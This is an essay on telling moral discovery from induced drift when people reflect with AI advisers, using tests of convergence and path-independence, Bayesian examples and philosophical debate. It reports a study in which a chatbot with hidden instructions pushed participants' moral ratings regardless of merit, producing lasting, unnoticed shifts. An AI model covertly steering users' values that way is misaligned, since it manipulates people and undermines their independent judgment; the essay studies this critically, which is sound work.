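# Convergence and path-independence as tests of moral discovery

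## Moral discovery, induced drift and the three tests

Convergence and path-independence are possible tests of whether someone who changed their mind about right and wrong discovered something or drifted. Moral reflection converges when people who start with different moral views end up with the same one. It is path-independent when a person would reach the same view regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments or who helped them think. The question of how to tell discovery from drift is older than computers, but it has become more practical now that people discuss their moral problems with AI systems.

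Suppose Anna eats meat and has never worried much about it. For a month she spends her evenings discussing it with an AI adviser. They talk about how farms keep pigs and chickens, whether fish feel pain, whether people need meat to stay healthy, and whether an animal that would never have lived without the farm has grounds for complaint. By the end she thinks eating meat is wrong, and she stops eating it. What would show that she learned something?

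Conversations much shorter than Anna's seem to change people's attitudes. Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, had 101 people talk briefly with ChatGPT-4o and compared their attitudes before and after. The participants became less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but not less convinced that it is normal or nice. This comparison only measures how much attitudes changed, and the results could be the same whether the chatbot gave people good reasons or just wore them down.

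### Why it is hard to tell

If the adviser had spent the month teaching Anna geography, anyone could check her answers against an atlas. She can also look up some of what she heard about meat, since whether people need it is largely a question about nutrition. But even if she had every fact right, she would still have to decide how much a pig's suffering weighs against a good dinner, and there is no agreed answer to check her decision against.

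A thought experiment from the debate over idealized values suggests that falling back on Anna's own judgment would prove little, even though she will probably say that the month opened her eyes. In it, a novel with no falsehoods or mistakes in logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, people who think that only their own interests should guide them. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She is now inclined to call the book brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it a better vision of life. She can predict both reactions, but that does not tell her which one is right.

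A process that changes a person's values can easily lead that person to endorse it, because the new values usually give them a reason to be glad of the change. Someone brainwashed into wanting to maximize paperclips would look back on the brainwashing with approval, because it led them to make more paperclips.

The same weakness affects everyday decisions. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines the habit of inferring "I should do it" from "I'll be glad I did it". The inference often seems fine. If Harman works on her paper tonight instead of going to a movie, she will be glad tomorrow, which seems like a reason to work. But the inference clearly fails if she will be glad because a drug has warped her perceptions, or because misleading evidence on an expedition has convinced her that the trip was worthwhile.

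Harman also describes cases that involve no drug and no misleading evidence. Parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant can predict that they will love the child they end up raising and be glad of their choice, whichever choice they make. Reasoning from that future gladness then supports both choices, and they can't both be what the parents should do. Anna may be in a similar position. Had the month gone differently, she might now be a meat-eater who is glad to have thought it through. Harman formulates a principle that might seem to justify this kind of reasoning. Under this principle, a person should now adopt a preference that she expects to hold reasonably later, provided that she won't be in a worse position to judge by then. Whether Anna meets that condition is the point in dispute.

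People may not notice when something other than good reasons changes their moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to push for a lower rating if the person's first rating was above 5 and a higher one if it was below 5. The direction of the push therefore depended only on the person's first rating, not on the merits of the case.

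Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot pushed for strictness, though only 26 people had ratings low enough to push up, and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it pushed for leniency. Two weeks later, the ratings had not returned to their earlier levels. Participants found this chatbot about as likable and convincing as a neutral one that avoided moral topics. So neither feeling that you heard a good argument nor still holding the new view weeks later is strong evidence that you learned something.

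Regret is not a reliable detector either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, partly to find users who had made value judgments that were not authentically their own. They found no confirmed case but caution against reading much into this, because their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs about the world and acted on them continued to hold those beliefs. In a separate set of user feedback, conversations with a marked potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. A method that relies on complaints will miss people whose values have shifted completely, because they have nothing to complain about.

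### Discovery and drift

It seems better, then, to define the two kinds of change by their causes. A moral discovery is a change of moral view that happens because the new view is correct or better supported. Induced drift is a change of moral view caused by features of the process that do not bear on whether the view is correct, such as the order of the arguments, their wording or the adviser's leaning.

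The ratings in the chatbot experiment are a very clear example of drift. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* has a good candidate for discovery. Many people start out thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages, while people do not change race. If a rule that treats the old and the young differently holds over whole lifetimes, it need not leave some people worse off than others the way a racial rule would. Some of them conclude that rationing by age might be acceptable under some conditions. They may be wrong, but the consideration that changed their minds is at least relevant to the question.

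On these definitions, a person can drift into a true belief. If eating meat is wrong, and Anna came to think so only because the adviser kept pressing her until she gave in, then she is right but has discovered nothing. Most real changes of mind probably involve both good reasons and pressure, and in those cases it makes more sense to ask how much of the change was drift.

What "correct" means here depends on one's metaethics, or view of what moral claims are about. On the realist view, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) calls "success theory", reflection is a search for moral truth and succeeds when a person's judgments track objective moral facts. On the idealizing subjectivist view, there are no such independent facts, and what is valuable for you is what you would value after ideal reflection. A subjectivist can still accuse Anna's adviser of causing drift, since a month with a pushy chatbot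 may be far from ideal reflection. But she can't explain what makes reflection ideal by appealing to an independent truth that it reaches.

### Reflective equilibrium

Much moral reasoning, probably including Anna's, roughly follows a method that the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. As the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person adjusts her general principles and particular judgments until they agree. Anna is sure that it's wrong to kick a dog for fun. She then considers the principle that hurting an animal requires a better reason than pleasure, but it would rule out her bacon sandwich. She can give up the sandwich, weaken the principle, or (less likely) decide that she was wrong about the dog. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgments all fit together.

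Rawls wanted people to start from considered judgments, the ones they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain, but even these stay open to revision. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person mostly makes her existing views more consistent. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she must test her views against rival principles and the arguments for them. Ideally she would consider all such principles and arguments, though nobody does.

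Nobody gets through all the arguments, and it was mostly the adviser who determined which ones Anna heard and when. Reaching equilibrium doesn't guarantee that she got it right either. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the method explains when a belief is justified, not when it is true, and an equilibrium may not last once new considerations come up. Different people may also reach different narrow equilibria, one typically utilitarian and another Kantian. Even if Anna's views fit together perfectly at the end of the month, they might have fitted together just as well around the opposite conclusion.

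### The three tests

To find out whether they would have, one has to compare courses of reflection. Call one complete course of reflection, from a starting view through a series of arguments to a final moral judgment, a run. Call that final judgment the verdict. The reflector is whoever or whatever does the reflecting, which here is Anna but could also be a formal model, a language model or a simulation of a person. The verdict can then be written as a function

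V(s, o, a)

where s is the starting view, o is the order of the arguments and a is the adviser. Each test changes one input and checks whether V stays the same:

- Convergence: V(s, o, a) = V(s′, o, a) for any two starting views s and s′.
- Order-independence: V(s, o, a) = V(s, o′, a) for any two orders o and o′ of the same arguments.
- Adviser-independence: V(s, o, a) = V(s, o, a′) for any two advisers a and a′.

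Path-independence is order-independence and adviser-independence together. If both hold throughout, then V depends on the starting view alone.

For Anna, convergence would mean that a cattle farmer and a lifelong vegetarian who went through the same month would end up agreeing with her. Order-independence would mean that she would have reached the same verdict if the adviser had started with nutrition and ended with the farms. Adviser-independence would mean that she would have reached it with another company's chatbot or a patient friend.

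A reflector can pass one test and fail another. Someone so stubborn that V(s, o, a) = s always ends with his starting view, so he is path-independent but never converges with anyone who started elsewhere. People who always side with the last argument they hear will converge if they hear the arguments in the same order, but they fail order-independence. People who adopt their adviser's opinion also converge if they share an adviser. So convergence under one adviser and one order is fairly weak evidence of moral discovery. Even a reflector who passes all three tests may not have discovered anything, since a bias common to all the runs would also make them agree. A failure might only mean that the question had no single answer.

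The equations above require exact constancy, so one pair of runs with different verdicts is enough to refute them. Hardly any real reflector would pass. Approximate constancy allows for small differences, either in the verdicts themselves (e.g. no two ratings more than one point apart) or in how often they differ (e.g. in no more than 5% of pairs). Someone has to choose the tolerance, and that choice can change the result. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the push towards leniency moved ratings by about half a point on average and the push towards strictness by about a point and a quarter. With a tolerance of one point for the average shift, the shift towards leniency would count as no change, although the chatbot plainly caused it.

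### Separating the effect from the noise

So far V has assigned exactly one verdict to each set of inputs, but real reflectors can reach different verdicts from the same inputs. If Anna relived the same month, with the same adviser and the same arguments in the same order, she might reach a different verdict because she slept badly in the second week. Language models also vary, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

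Repeat disagreement is how often two runs under identical conditions end in different verdicts, and it is the noise level of a test. Excess disagreement is the disagreement between runs under different conditions minus the repeat disagreement. For example, if identical runs differ 15% of the time and reordered runs differ 20% of the time, order accounts for 5 percentage points. Without the identical runs, a researcher would wrongly attribute all 20 points to order.

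Five points may sound like very little, but a bit of algebra shows that it can hide a lot. Take one reflector and a yes-or-no verdict. Let *p* be her chance of condemning meat-eating under one order and *q* her chance under the other. Two independent runs in different orders disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), depending on which order it is, and these average out at *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtract the second quantity from the first and what remains is

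excess disagreement = (*p* − *q*)²

Squaring shrinks small effects. If the order cuts her chance of condemning meat-eating from 60% to 50%, the excess is only one percentage point, whereas a cut from 80% to 30% gives an excess of 25 points.

Across a group of reflectors, the excess is the average of these squares. So 5 points could mean that one reflector in twenty reverses completely while order makes no difference to the rest, or that one in five drops from 80% to 30%. The excess is the same in both cases, so it is worth comparing *p* and *q* directly as well.

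Detecting a 5-point difference also takes many runs. With 200 independent pairs of each kind, 15% and 20% are 30 and 40 pairs, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap reaches twice its standard error only at about 460 pairs of each kind.

Experiments on people can rarely compare identical runs, but a control condition can partly substitute for them. In the chatbot experiment, the same participants also had neutral conversations about other scenarios, and their average rating of those scenarios barely moved, from 5.58 to 5.55. This is only partly reassuring, because individual rises and falls could have cancelled out. The average also combines high and low first ratings, whereas the chatbot pushed down only ratings that began above 5 and pushed up mainly those that began below it. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, which could produce a similar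 pattern without the chatbot's influence. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that excluded this explanation.

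## What agreement between runs is evidence of

Suppose that five runs of Anna's month, with different starting views, orders of argument and advisers, all end in the verdict that eating meat is wrong. It is tempting to conclude that reflection found something out. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. All the runs ended in the same verdict.
2. This is unlikely to have happened by chance.
3. If the verdict is correct, and reflection is a good way of finding out what is correct, the runs would tend to agree.
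4. No other explanation of the agreement is as good.
5. So the runs probably agree because the verdict is correct.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and any of its premises can fail. Even the runs that seem to agree may not. Anna may mean that nobody should buy meat from a factory farm, while the cattle farmer now thinks that killing an animal for food is always wrong. Rumfitt (2022), in *Truth, Marks of Truth, and Conditionals*, argues that a claim can be assessed as true or false only if different speakers can attach the same sense to it and know that they do. A researcher who only records "wrong" or "not wrong" can't be sure that Anna and the farmer mean the same thing. She could check by asking both of them about a deer that a hunter shot, or a hen that died of old age.

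Chance is easier to rule out as an explanation, because more runs make accidental agreement less likely. If each run were a coin toss, two runs would agree half the time, but five would all agree only one time in sixteen.

The third premise assumes that the question has a correct answer and that the reflectors respond to whatever makes it correct. Philosophers call this tracking the truth. Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, gives the example of someone who sees that a die has come up 6. She knows it partly because, if it had come up 4, she would have looked and believed that it was a 4. A researcher can't change whether a moral principle is true to see if Anna's belief changes too, but can change the facts she hears. If the adviser gave her convincing evidence that pigs feel nothing and she still condemned eating bacon, then the pigs' suffering probably wasn't what led her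 to the verdict.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth premise, because there are many other reasons why people might agree.

### Agreement because of how things are

Williams thinks that in science, investigators ideally converge on an answer, and the best explanation of their convergence involves the fact that the answer represents how things are. He thinks people might one day agree about ethics too, but that there is no coherent hope of explaining their agreement in this way, at least on very general questions.

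Williams argues that some of our beliefs depend less on our own point of view than others do. The less dependent beliefs together form a picture of the world that he calls the absolute conception. Investigators very different from us could arrive at it, and it would help explain how we were able to arrive at it too. This is his reply to the objection that "how things are" is an empty phrase because we can only describe the world by repeating what we already believe about it.

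The colour green probably has no place in that picture, because it depends on having eyes like ours. But we can still know that grass is green. An account of how colour vision works shows that it reliably helps us get around the physical world, so learning the explanation gives us no reason to stop trusting our eyes. Williams thinks an explanation of moral beliefs would not support them in the same way. It would presumably come from the social sciences, and it might show that a society's moral concepts help its members get around their social world. But this is true of any society that functions at all, so they couldn't learn from it whether theirs is a good way to live compared with others.

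Williams partly accepts a reply on behalf of ethics that appeals to what he calls thick concepts, such as *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*, which both describe something and give a reason for action. Suppose Anna and the farmer watch a worker beat a pig with a pipe, and both call it brutal. They agree because their judgments track what the worker did. If he had been dragging the pig out of a fire, neither would have called it brutal. Williams allows that people who use such concepts carefully can have ethical knowledge.

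He thinks this stops working once people ask whether they should live by these concepts at all. They then need very general words like "right", and the world does not guide the use of those words the way the beating guides the use of "brutal". He concludes that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, because it unsettles the thick concepts people had been using and does not replace them with equally good knowledge. If he is right, what happens on farms may explain why Anna and the farmer agree about many things along the way, without explaining any agreement on the final verdict.

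Williams can imagine, at best, agreement on what kind of life suits human beings, based partly on facts about human nature. He finds that idea intelligible but doubts that the facts would pick out one kind of life. People would mainly agree in how they live and what they want, and most of their shared moral beliefs would follow from that.

David Wiggins, another British philosopher, also holds that agreement needs the right sort of explanation, but ethics has a better chance of meeting his condition. An explanation of a belief is vindicating, roughly, if it shows that there is nothing else to think. Children everywhere come to believe that 7 + 5 = 12 because they learn to count, and anyone who counts properly can get no other answer. The number 12 doesn't have to act on their brains. Wiggins thinks that some moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is unjust, also have vindicating explanations.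 A vindicating explanation of Anna's verdict would have to show that the reasons for it (pigs suffer, most people can live well without pork, enjoying a meal is not enough to justify the suffering) leave no room for another conclusion.

This is a fairer demand to make of ethics, but it is hard to use as a test. The claim that enjoying a meal is not enough to justify the suffering is itself a moral judgment, and a committed meat-eater rejects it. Someone worn down by a month of pressure may also feel that there is nothing else to think. Williams rejects the comparison with mathematics because any consistent piece of mathematics, however dull, is part of mathematics, while two consistent moral outlooks can contradict each other.

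Wiggins also counts convergence among the marks of truth, though Rumfitt doubts that it is one. Even if Wiggins is right that true claims tend to attract agreement, it doesn't follow that claims which attract agreement tend to be true.

So far we have treated agreement as possible evidence of correctness, which is something separate from it. Anti-realists can see a closer connection between the two. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, argues that moral claims can be true without a realist account of what makes them true, because truth may consist in different things in different subjects. He compares truth with identity, which for a table over time arguably consists in a continuous path through space and time, but for numbers consists in something else.

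In some subjects it makes little sense to suppose that the truth could be forever beyond us. A joke can't be funny if humans couldn't, even in principle, see that it is. Wright notes that many people feel the same about morality. He proposes that truth in such subjects can amount to what he calls superassertibility. Roughly, a claim is superassertible if there is a good case for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information.

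On this view, a verdict that holds up under new arguments and from new starting points has passed part of the test that makes it true. But it must also have a good case behind it to begin with, and five people who gave in to the same pushy adviser don't have one. So Wright's anti-realist has to rule out a shared bias as well.

### Five runs that agree

A small calculation shows how much a shared bias matters. Take a yes-or-no question and three hypotheses about the runs, each with a starting probability of 1/3:

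- Discovery: each run reaches the correct verdict with probability 0.9.
- Independent noise: each run reaches either verdict with probability 0.5.
- Shared bias: each run reaches the verdict that the bias favours with probability 0.9, whether or not it is correct.

Now five runs all agree. Under discovery, the chance of this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59 (the chance that all five are wrong together is only 0.1⁵, which is small enough to ignore). Under independent noise it is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625, since they could all say yes or all say no. Under shared bias it is about 0.59 again. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each hypothesis is its starting probability times the chance it gave to the result, divided by the sum of these products for all three. For discovery, the starting probabilities cancel out and this gives

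0.59 / (0.59 + 0.0625 + 0.59) ≈ 0.47.

Five runs in perfect agreement have raised the probability of discovery from 0.33 to 0.47. Ten would raise it to just under 0.5, and no number of runs of the same kind would raise it above 0.5, because agreement can rule out noise but supports shared bias exactly as much as discovery. Someone who began by thinking bias six times as likely as discovery could never raise the probability of discovery above 1/7 this way.

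If bias produces agreement more reliably than discovery does, each additional run that agrees makes discovery less likely. Suppose each biased run reaches the favoured verdict with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9. After twenty runs in perfect agreement, the probability of discovery is about 0.25, lower than before the runs. Honest reflection on a difficult question should sometimes go wrong, so perfect agreement is a little suspicious.

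Agreement is stronger evidence of discovery when the bias doesn't push every run the same way. For example, each of the five runs could have a pushy adviser, like the chatbot Teng and colleagues used, with a coin toss deciding which way it pushes. If the push settles the verdict, all five runs will agree only as often as five coin tosses do, so the probability of agreement under shared bias drops to 0.0625. If all five agree anyway, the probability of discovery rises to about 0.83.

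| Hypothesis | Before any runs | After five similar runs agree | After five varied runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Independent noise | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Shared bias | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

One well-chosen run can provide even more evidence. Suppose the five similar runs that agreed are followed by a sixth in which the adviser pushes the other way. The chance that it agrees with the rest is 0.9 under discovery but now only 0.1 under shared bias. The probability of discovery rises from 0.47 to about 0.85 if the sixth run agrees, and falls below 0.1 if it doesn't. A sixth run just like the others could only have raised it to 0.49.

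These are probabilities of discovery. The probability that the verdict is correct can be higher, because a bias can also favour the truth. If the bias is equally likely to favour the correct or the incorrect verdict, then after five similar runs the probability of discovery is 0.47, but the probability that the verdict is correct is about 0.74.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for moral reflection. But the ceiling appears whenever a rival explanation makes the agreement at least as likely as discovery does, whatever the exact figures are.

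### Which variations help

Scientists face the same problem when they get one result by several methods. Checking whether a result survives a change of method is called robustness analysis, and Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* gives an account of when it works. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He wondered whether the cause was peculiar to this pollen, whose grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so he tried the pollen of other plants. It moved too. To test whether the cause was some vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, and they moved as well.

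Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued. Eventually the physicist Jean Perrin concluded that it must come from movements inside the liquid, as Einstein's 1905 work implied.

Each of these experiments helped because some rival explanation predicted that the motion would stop. If a vital force moves the grains, powdered rock should lie still. A thousand more slides of the original pollen would not have counted against that idea. In general, Schupbach requires a new method to discriminate between the favoured explanation and a rival, so that the favoured one would strongly explain getting the same result again and the rival would strongly explain not getting it.

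He also shows that if the two explanations can't both be true, the gain from eliminating the rival depends on how plausible it was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. In the example above, shared bias was as plausible as discovery and fitted the five runs equally well, so there was a lot to gain from eliminating it. Noise was already down to 0.05 by then, so eliminating it would only have raised the probability of discovery from 0.47 to 0.5.

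In real cases, two explanations of moral agreement can often both be true. Anna may have heard good arguments from an adviser who also pressed her too hard. Schupbach covers this kind of case too. As long as the pressure is enough to explain the agreement, the agreement gives little extra reason to believe that the arguments contributed to it. If Anna still holds the verdict once the pressure is gone, her agreement can again be evidence that the arguments contributed.

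A result can also fail the test. Early electron micrographs of bacteria repeatedly showed a bag-shaped structure that biologists named the mesosome. It did not appear when researchers prepared the samples differently, and biologists concluded that the earlier pictures had agreed because the preparation had created the structure.

Agreement between runs can be good evidence even when the runs aren't independent of each other. Independence does help. If five methods each mislead us 20% of the time, and do so independently, they will all mislead us together only about 3 times in 10,000. But Schupbach points out that Brown's experiments were nowhere near independent in this sense. They used much the same setup, and if it had misled Brown about one powder, it would probably have misled him about the next. They were still good experiments, because the few things he changed were the things that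 mattered.

Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that agreement between lines of evidence does not make a good argument just because they rest on different materials, assumptions or theories. If Anna consults a chatbot, a friend and a priest, and all three hold the view that is common where she lives, their agreement is little evidence of whether that view is right, however varied the advisers may seem.

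Schupbach means his account to cover theoretical models as well as experiments. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the account has limits for theoretical models, which matters if the reflectors are formal models or simulated people.

### Rival explanations of moral agreement

To apply this to Anna's verdict, a researcher needs to know which rival explanations to rule out. Conformity, a shared culture, shared training data and a shared evolutionary past seem especially important.

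Conformity is probably the easiest explanation to test. People may agree because they know what the others think, or because they want to please whoever is asking. A researcher can keep them apart and collect their verdicts in private. She could also tell half of them that most earlier participants concluded that eating meat is wrong, and tell the other half the opposite. If conformity explains the agreement, the two halves should now reach different verdicts.

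A common culture is harder to remove. Anna, the farmer and the lifelong vegetarian start with different views about meat, but they may all have grown up with pets and picture books about talking pigs. Varying their starting views doesn't remove that shared influence. The researcher would have to include people who grew up treating animals differently, such as those from villages where every family slaughters its own. Even then, the participants may still share influences, because most societies have been in contact for a long time. This contact is also a problem for anyone who treats historical agreement, such as the spread of opposition to slavery, as evidence of moral discovery.

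Shared training data is a rival explanation for agreement whenever language models take part, as reflectors or as advisers. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so swapping one for another may change less than it seems to. It would be better to train several models on deliberately different text, for instance by removing most writing about animal ethics from one collection and most cookery writing from another. If the models still agreed, shared text on those subjects would be a less likely explanation. Developers may also have trained a model to give consistent answers, in which case its answers might agree across runs whatever text it was trained on.

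### Evolution as a rival

Some philosophers think that our shared evolutionary past undermines much of what we believe about morality. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have any good reason to hold the belief, though that doesn't make it false. (One species of baobab does grow wild there.) If everyone in your town had taken the pill, you would all agree about baobabs, but your agreement would not be evidence that the belief is true.

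According to an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection largely shaped our values, and it favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not it was morally correct. Richard Joyce argues that we can explain our moral beliefs without mentioning any moral truths, by an inborn capacity that evolved because it helped people cooperate. Sharon Street argues that it would be an enormous coincidence if values shaped this way happened to match moral truths that don't depend on us. If they are right, people from every culture could agree on a verdict because they have inherited the same dispositions.

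These arguments are very controversial. One objection is that they prove too much, because they also threaten other kinds of belief. But the evolutionary explanation doesn't have to be proven to weaken the argument from agreement. If it is reasonably plausible and makes agreement about as likely as discovery does, it limits how strongly agreement can support discovery, just as the shared bias did.

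The obvious variation would be to test reflectors with a different evolutionary history, ideally intelligent aliens, but none are available. Although language models did not evolve, they learned from text written by people who did.

Varying the question is a partial substitute. Some debunking arguments are local, targeting only some of our values. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not universal benevolence, and that François Jaquet argues that it undercuts values that come from our tendency to favour our own species. If evolution mainly led us to favour ourselves and our own kind, it easily explains why people agree that parents should look after their children. It less easily explains why people with very different starting views would come to agree that a pig's suffering matters more than their dinner.

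So agreement on Anna's verdict may be better evidence than agreement on a more comfortable one. But the test is fairly weak, because it is easy to think of an evolutionary explanation for almost anything. For example, perhaps people evolved to feel for helpless infants, and a squealing pig sets off the same feeling.

Whether evolution is a rival depends on one's metaethics. Dale and Saad compare morality with etiquette. Nobody would try to debunk the rules of etiquette by pointing out that they come from our attitudes, because we already think our attitudes settle what those rules are. Street, a constructivist, takes a similar view of morality. She holds that the moral facts are those that a certain procedure would construct from people's own moral attitudes, so if evolution had given us different attitudes, the moral facts would have been different too. For a constructivist, the attitudes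 that Anna and the farmer inherited are part of what makes a verdict correct for them. A constructivist therefore doesn't need to find reflectors without those attitudes, but still needs to know whether Anna's verdict follows from them or from a month of talking to a persistent chatbot.

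## What disagreement between runs shows

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. One of his teachers in Montreal had told him that Harvard's W. V. Quine could easily outdo Oxford's A. J. Ayer. At Oxford he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true just because of what the words mean ("All bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which are true for some further reason. In his second year he read Quine's argument that this distinction is a mistake. He worked hard at the argument and decided that Quine was wrong.

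In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the first lecture in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, Cohen (2000) writes that he studied at Oxford and accepts the analytic/synthetic distinction, while most people of his generation who studied at Harvard reject it. He can't believe this is an accident. He thinks that students at each university were especially impressed by the arguments they heard in person from teachers they knew. So in some sense he believes in the distinction because he went to Oxford, and going to Oxford is no reason to believe in it.

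This is roughly how adviser-independence fails in ordinary life, though it isn't a clean test because the students at Harvard weren't copies of Cohen. He also imagines a cleaner case about morality. Cohen grew up in a communist home and became an uncompromising egalitarian. Meeting an identical twin who had grown up in a middle-of-the-road home and didn't mind limited inequality would shake his confidence, even if the twin offered no new argument.

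Anna can imagine a twin like this too. Suppose a researcher reran her month with a different adviser, and this other Anna ended it eating meat with a clear conscience. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan asks about her own alternative self, "What if she is the right one, and I am the shadow?" She calls this kind of worry genealogical anxiety.

### The argument from the other path

The worry can be turned into an argument:

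1. At most one of the two verdicts is correct.
2. Anna could easily have taken the other path.
3. She has no independent reason to trust her own path more than the other one.
4. So her way of reflecting could easily have given her a false belief.

Anna's belief isn't safe. Philosophers call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false, and many of them think that knowledge requires safety. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, but she doesn't know the time, because she would have been wrong if she had looked five minutes later.

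Moral beliefs need a slightly different definition, based on whether the same method could easily have produced a false answer to the same question. If eating meat is wrong, it would presumably still have been wrong if Anna had had another adviser, so in a trivial sense her belief could not easily have been false. The same is true of a guess that 17 × 24 is 408, even though guessing could easily have produced a wrong answer.

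If only one verdict can be correct and Anna could easily have taken either path, then at least one of the two Annas is wrong, and it was partly luck which one she became. But she might reply that the other path used a different and worse method. Someone whose parents taught him that the earth is round needn't doubt it just because flat-earthers would have taught him otherwise. This reply fails only if Anna has no reason to trust her own path more than the other.

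Even so, the conclusion is a little too strong. Anna's path may be the better one even if she has no reason to think so, and then her belief might be safe. It follows only that, for all she can tell, her belief isn't safe.

Cohen's own argument is about rationality, not safety. He thinks you lack good reason to believe something over a rival claim unless you can justifiably believe that your grounds are better than the other side's. People often can't justifiably believe this about the convictions they grew up with, so those convictions seem irrational. Cohen isn't sure the argument is sound, but he doesn't find it easy to say what is wrong with it.

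For a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, it is possible to work out how much error a given amount of disagreement implies. Suppose that Anna condemns eating meat in 70% of the months she might have had and accepts it in the other 30%. Then at least 30% of those months end in error, and 70% do if the majority is wrong. Two runs picked at random will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In general, if two random runs disagree with probability *d*, the share of wrong verdicts is at least

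(1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2.

If *d* is 20%, at least 11% of the verdicts are wrong. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on error, because a shared bias could make every run wrong.

A researcher who wants to know whether the adviser made a difference should subtract repeat disagreement from the total. But the total matters to anyone deciding how far to trust Anna's verdict. If sleeping badly in the second week could easily have led her to the opposite verdict, her belief is no safer than if the adviser had been responsible.

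### Whether both verdicts could be right

Brian Barry objected to Cohen with the example of two people who see the same play and disagree about how good it is. They agree about its strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently, and both admit that their reasons aren't conclusive. Barry asks why this should make either of them irrational. Cohen replies that it depends on how they explain the disagreement. If each thinks he is the better judge of plays, both can comfortably keep their opinions. If they agree that only their backgrounds differ, Cohen finds it peculiar that they keep them.

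Barry's side can appeal to permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, describes how the same evidence may rationally lead two people to different theories if one cares most about how much a theory explains and the other about how simple it is. Two Annas might likewise differ in how far they trust strong feelings over general principles.

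But rational beliefs can be false. Jurors may reasonably disagree about whether a defendant committed murder, but only one side is right. Similarly, permissivism might show that Anna is rational in both runs without making both verdicts correct. It may not even show that she is rational in both, because, as Vavova points out, people can violate their own standards. Anna may value consistency and still, after a month of argument, accept something that conflicts with her other beliefs. If another adviser would have led her to the opposite verdict, that is some evidence that this happened.

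Denying that at most one verdict is correct requires a claim about morality as well as about evidence. Perhaps some moral questions have no determinate answer, just as no exact number of hairs separates being bald from not being bald. Whether it is wrong to eat mussels, which may or may not feel anything, might be such a question. If so, neither Anna has a false belief in the usual sense. But if one of them is *sure* that eating mussels is wrong, she is still making a mistake, because the question isn't settled.

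Two verdicts can also differ without contradicting each other. One Anna may give up meat as a personal ideal, while the other concludes that nobody is obliged to give it up. A researcher who counts this as disagreement will overestimate how often the runs go wrong.

### How easily Anna could have taken the other path

Cohen went to Oxford on little more than a whim, so he could easily have gone to Harvard. Other possible histories are more remote. For example, Anna might be a keen meat-eater today if a cult of hunters had kidnapped her at the age of six, but that gives her little reason to doubt her verdict on eating meat.

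Vavova illustrates the difference with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, with someone stimulating you to have the experience of drinking coffee. In the other, she confesses that yesterday she tossed a coin to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, and she won't tell you how it landed. Only the confession is new evidence, because an error that was merely possible now has a probability of 50%.

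A researcher should therefore draw the runs at random from the paths Anna might really have taken, with likelier paths drawn more often. If she instead keeps trying new orders of the arguments until one reverses Anna's verdict, she shows only that Anna could have gone wrong, which Anna probably knew, and not that this could easily have happened. If 3 out of 10,000 randomly chosen orders reverse the verdict, Anna fails the exact test of order-independence but has little reason to worry about the order in which she considered the arguments.

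Some philosophers doubt that the other path matters in its own right. Anna can find thoughtful people who eat meat without imagining another self. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that if learning that our beliefs depend on arbitrary features of our background undermines them, it does so because disagreement is significant. According to Vavova, White (2010) takes a similar view in *You just believe that because*. He considers a version of Cohen's story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but they would reject the distinction if it had any. White grants that Cohen should still worry, and thinks that on any plausible explanation this is a worry about disagreement.

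Vavova objects that people can have reason to doubt a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole country, the lack of dissent is no reason to trust what people there believe. She treats disagreement and outside influence as two kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake.

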